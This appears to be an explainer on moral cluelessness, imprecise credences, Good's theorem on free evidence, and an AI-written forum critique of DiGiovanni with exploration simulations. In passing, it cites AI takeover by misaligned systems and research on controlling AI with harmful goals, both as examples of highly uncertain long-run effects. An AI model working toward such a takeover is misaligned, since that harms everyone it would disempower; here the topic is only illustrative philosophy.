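In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a smaller example, helping an old woman across the road. This slightly delays both people, and then everyone whose path they cross. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds means a different sperm fertilises the egg. Everything the resulting person does is then an effect of the helper's choice. These effects don't fade, because they reach more people in each generation, and they don't cancel out exactly. If 10,000 effects are each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero. The chance that helping the woman turns out for the best is therefore close to 50%.

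Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two stories cancel out in the comparison of expected values, so the helper can decide by the foreseeable effects. Some philosophers object that giving equal probabilities to unknown possibilities leads to contradictions. For example, somebody who knows nothing about a book's colour could give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or one tenth (if there are ten colours). Greaves agrees that the principle fails in general, but thinks equal probabilities are clearly right when each story has an exact mirror image.

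Mosquito nets are a harder case, an example of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. We have specific reasons to expect their long-run effects to be good, different reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh these against each other. A saved child adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years, and probably descendants too. But parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer children. A larger population might exhaust resources or produce more inventions. Charities that pay for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. The arguments on each side are not symmetrical, so we have no reason to assume that they cancel out.

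Adding detail to a cost-effectiveness model would help only a little. In a talk, Greaves (2020) praised GiveWell for extending its model of bed nets. In 2012 the model counted little besides the deaths of young children, and by 2020 it also included stillbirths, treatment costs and mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. But it still left out effects on the size of later generations, which she expects to matter more than everything in the model, even after weighting by probability.

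One way to describe such doubt is with imprecise credences, which are ranges of probabilities rather than single numbers. A donor might put the chance that a larger population is good at anywhere from 10% to 90%, with no reason to prefer one figure in that range to another. Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. People face the same kind of problem when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most do so without feeling paralysed.

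### Nets or a day as Batman's sidekick

In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Andreas Mogensen asks what a donor should do when their credences are imprecise, covering a range of probabilities. He considers the maximality rule, under which a donor prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the range. He applies the rule to two charities. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant the wish of a seriously ill child.

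Mogensen argues that a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets. Part of his argument relies on an estimate by philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, a change in the risk of one in ten million billion matters as much as one child's life. Nets could change the risk by that much in either direction, through their effects on population, technology or the environment. Some reasonable probabilities for these effects will therefore favour Make-A-Wish.

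If this is right, a donor cannot use the studies in the earlier sections to work out which charity does the most good overall. Those studies improve estimates of near-term effects, but even a tenfold change in the estimated cost of saving a life would leave the range of possible long-run effects almost as wide as before.

Mogensen does not claim to have proved this. He can't show that a reasonable person's range of probabilities must be so wide, so he relies on the reader's intuition that it is. He thinks the maximality rule is too plausible to rule out but doesn't insist that it is correct, and he is inclined to believe that nets are better. Adding more charities may also change the comparison. A donor who fears that nets cause overpopulation should expect family planning to do more good than granting wishes. A stricter rule, which allows only options that are best under some probability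 in the range, might then exclude Make-A-Wish and still allow nets.

The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out that the maximality rule also has an awkward consequence. Suppose someone's probability that a claim is true ranges from 10% to 90%. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But each bet has a positive expected value under some probabilities in the range and a negative one under others, so the rule allows the person to decline first one and then the other. Defenders of the rule can answer that the person should judge the two choices together as a plan, since taking both bets is better than declining both under every probability.

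### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, thinks that unawareness is a deeper problem than weighing known arguments. He uses the term to mean that no one has thought of many of the futures that matter, and that people know others only as vague labels. He would compare two options by calculating their expected values under every reasonable way of filling in the missing details, and would call one better only if it had the higher expected value in all of them.

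He expects that this will almost never happen when the goal is to help everyone who will ever live. A label such as "misaligned AI takes over" covers futures of very different value. The possibilities people have thought of are also unrepresentative of the rest, because people find them through their interests, reading and friends. Discovering a new reason to think a programme harmful should probably change someone's view of the reasons still undiscovered, but nobody knows by how much.

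His example is research on controlling AI systems that might have harmful goals. He guesses that working on it could lower the chance of a permanent AI takeover by as much as two percentage points or raise it by one, perhaps by making AI companies complacent. He says the figures are "pulled out of thin air" and that this is his point, since a more exact guess would be more arbitrary.

DiGiovanni concludes that concern for everybody's welfare gives no reason to prefer any option to any other. People can still act for other reasons, such as honesty or care for those close to them. He answers Greaves's doubt about everyday choices by arguing that people cannot give exact probabilities there either, but their estimates are good enough that the remaining error seldom changes the choice.

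### Why free information should help

So far, information has never made a decision worse on average, except through its cost or the delay. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967 for people whose probabilities are single numbers. Suppose a free study has several possible results. P(e) is the probability of result e, and V(A|e) is the expected value of option A once the donor knows e. The donor can expect:

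deciding now: the largest, over all options A, of Σ P(e) × V(A|e)

deciding after the study: Σ P(e) × (the largest, over all options A, of V(A|e))

N is the option that looks best now. The donor can still choose N after any result, so the best option at that point is at least as good as N. Each term in the sum for deciding later is therefore at least as large as the matching term for N, and the total is at least as large as the total for N. As in the earlier examples, the study adds no value unless some result would change the choice.

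In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz considers the conclusion false as Good stated it and looks for the assumptions behind the proof. One is that learning affects only the choice. But learning who the murderer is makes a detective novel less enjoyable, even if the information was free. The proof also doesn't cover a study that has long-run effects of its own.

### When learning widens the range

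Good's theorem can also fail when a donor's probabilities are ranges. Suppose a health programme does 24 units of good per dollar if its long-run effect is good and nothing if it is bad, while an alternative reliably does 10. The programme is equally likely to raise or lower the population. The donor's probability that a larger population is good runs from 10% to 90%, and if a larger one isn't good, a smaller one is.

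Before any study, the chance that the long-run effect is good is exactly 50%, whatever the chance that a larger population is good. If that chance is 30%, for example, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7. The programme's expected value is therefore 12, and the donor funds it. Then a free study shows whether the programme raises or lowers the population. If it raises the population, the chance that the effect is good becomes the chance that a larger population is good, which is anywhere from 10% to 90%. If it lowers the population, the range is the same. Philosophers call this change from an exact probability to a wide range dilation.

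The table shows how much good per dollar several donors expect. The last donor has the whole range of these expectations and chooses the option with the best worst case.

| Probability that a larger population is good | No study | Study shows a rise | Study shows a fall | Average with the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 70% | 12 | 16.8 | 10 | 13.4 |
| 90% | 12 | 21.6 | 10 | 15.8 |
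| 10% to 90%, judged by the worst case | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Good proved that each donor with a single probability does at least as well with the study as without it. The cautious donor switches to the alternative whatever the study finds, and would give up a sixth of the budget to avoid hearing the result. The maximality rule allows either option after the study, so it permits refusing the study but does not require it.

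In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) show that Good's theorem fails under the plausible rules for making decisions with imprecise beliefs. They prefer rules that permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to. In the example, the problem disappears if a further study settles whether a larger population is good. The donor would then get 24 half the time and 10 otherwise, an average of 17. A partial answer can leave a cautious donor worse off than either no answer or a complete one.

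### Is research the exception?

Research looks like the natural choice for a donor who doesn't know what else to fund. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that learning is useful for almost any goal, and the commenter sees no reason why helping everybody should be different. The commenter reasons that if people could in principle find out which actions help, at least some steps towards finding out should be better than doing nothing. The commenter concedes that learning can widen the range of estimates, that some people with imprecise probabilities might pay to avoid it, and that it always takes some resources.

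The same comment quotes DiGiovanni's main reply, that learning has unpredictable effects too. Someone who spends an evening studying whether a programme is robust, instead of reflecting on virtue ethics, may have different ideas in mind afterwards and attempt something worse. DiGiovanni expects readers to find such worries petty, but thinks this is because people give too much weight to the effects they intend.

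*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes difficult questions from ones that nobody could answer however carefully they investigated, and says it is far too early to assume that questions about long-run effects belong in the second group. This is a good reason not to call them unanswerable. But DiGiovanni needs only the weaker claim that, on present evidence, nobody can say whether more inquiry will do more good than harm.

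### Agents that explore and agents that wait

In 2026 the forum held an essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and published eligible entries during *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote one of them, *The Learning Trap*, and designed and programmed the essay's simulations. A software engineer chose the line of criticism from several the model proposed, reproduced the results and entered the essay.

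In one simulation, an agent chooses 500 times among ten projects and a safe option worth zero. The projects' true values come from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half do harm. Each time the agent funds a project, it gets a noisy measurement of that project's value. The table shows the average total over 300 runs.

| Agent | How it chooses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Updates a single probability distribution and favours what looks best, with some random exploration | 661 |
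| Free-picking | Has a range of beliefs and picks at random among the options that nothing clearly beats | 670 |
| Defaulting | Has the same range, but funds a project only if its worst-case expected value is above zero | 0 |
| Random | Picks any project | about 0 |

An agent that knew the best project from the start would average about 770. The defaulting agent never funded anything in 300 runs. It started with a range of −1.5 to +1.5 for each project's expected value and never collected the data that would have narrowed it. The free-picking agent started with the same range and did about as well as the precise agent. Its 11 possible choices fell to fewer than two on average by step 100.

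Both successful agents get noisy observations of the outcome they care about, as Naguib's simulated funder does when it pays for an evaluation. A donor to a bed net programme can observe a fall in malaria deaths but not the population in 2300.

Another simulation removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two actions with exactly opposite values, with no evidence about which is better. Over 200,000 trials, following a best guess gained 0.001 on average (standard error 0.002), no better or worse than flipping a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

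The simulation was bound to give this result, because the guess has no connection to the truth. The simulation also resembles Greaves's harmless case more than the case of nets. If one of the two actions also saved a child for certain, an agent that always chose it would come out one life ahead on average. The simulation includes nothing like the specific, unmatched reasons that make nets hard to judge.

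In the essay's main argument for exploring, an agent can stay in a familiar field that yields 1 unit per step or try an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the unfamiliar field yields 2 units per step. Otherwise, the first contact does 50 units of harm and the agent goes back. One visit is enough to learn which kind of field it is. If the field is good, exploring gains 1 extra unit in each of T steps. If it is bad, exploring loses 50 units plus the 1 that the familiar field would have yielded in that step. Exploring is therefore better when p is above:

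51 / (T + 51)

| Steps (T) | Threshold for p | Is exploring better for every p from 0.15 to 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | No |
| 50 | 0.51 | No |
| 100 | 0.34 | No |
| 250 | 0.17 | No |
| 500 | 0.09 | Yes |

With 500 steps, even an agent whose probability ranges from 0.15 to 0.9 should explore under the maximality rule, because exploring gains about 32 units on average even at 0.15. The essay argues that a donor who can't compare single acts may still be able to compare plans, much as taking both of Elga's bets is clearly better than declining both.

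### DiGiovanni's replies

DiGiovanni answered that he had never recommended inaction, because on his view concern for everyone's welfare gives no reason to favour doing nothing either. The essay had anticipated this and replied that his argument would then have almost no practical effect, because people could go on funding whatever they liked. DiGiovanni disagrees, because people may have other reasons for choosing one option over another. The defaulting agent's failure is therefore evidence against giving nothing in response to cluelessness, a reaction that Greaves calls common and understandable, but not against DiGiovanni's argument. The engineer accepted that this argument doesn't strongly favour inaction, but still expects the evidence gained by acting to make action better.

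DiGiovanni also objected that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that could reverse the answer. In the simulation, one visit reveals everything that matters, but in Grilo's work on soil animals, his recommendations changed several times as he and his readers found new considerations. The engineer replied that more information should shrink the set of options that nobody can rank. It often will, but the population example shows that a true and relevant finding can enlarge that set.

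His remaining objection was that nobody knows how many steps there are. Exploring is worthwhile only if enough time remains to use what the agent has learned, and learning everything that matters might take a very long time. Suppose the agent thinks T could be anywhere from 100 to 500. At a probability of 0.15, exploring loses about 28 units if T is 100 and gains 32 if it is 500, so neither plan is better in every case. Even with 500 steps, exploring is no longer better at that probability if first contact could do 90 units of harm instead of 50. According to the essay, a longer horizon can make up for any finite harm, but this helps only an agent who knows that the horizon is long.

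The engineer thinks the real disagreement is about evidence. People can make forecasts for the next few years, check them, and improve. The engineer expects this skill to carry over to the far future, while DiGiovanni apparently does not. Old forecasts could test part of this. If accuracy drops steeply between one year and twenty, there is little reason to trust forecasts about centuries. A slow drop would support the engineer's view, though it wouldn't account for possibilities that no forecaster has considered.

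Even if research narrows the range, a donor may need a great deal of research. Suppose saving a child is worth 1 unit, the long-run effects are worth anywhere from −100 to +100, and the alternative is worth zero. A donor who thinks every value in that range is equally likely expects 1 unit from the nets and funds them. Learning the true value before choosing would raise the expected value to 25.5 units, so this donor could spend up to 96% of the budget on finding out. A donor who follows the maximality rule cannot rank the two options, because the total value of the nets could be anywhere from −99 to +101. If each study halves the range without moving its centre, the lower end would still be about −0.6 after six studies, and the whole range would be above zero only after the seventh. A study that moved the centre could settle the question sooner, and one that uncovered a new consideration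 could widen the range again.
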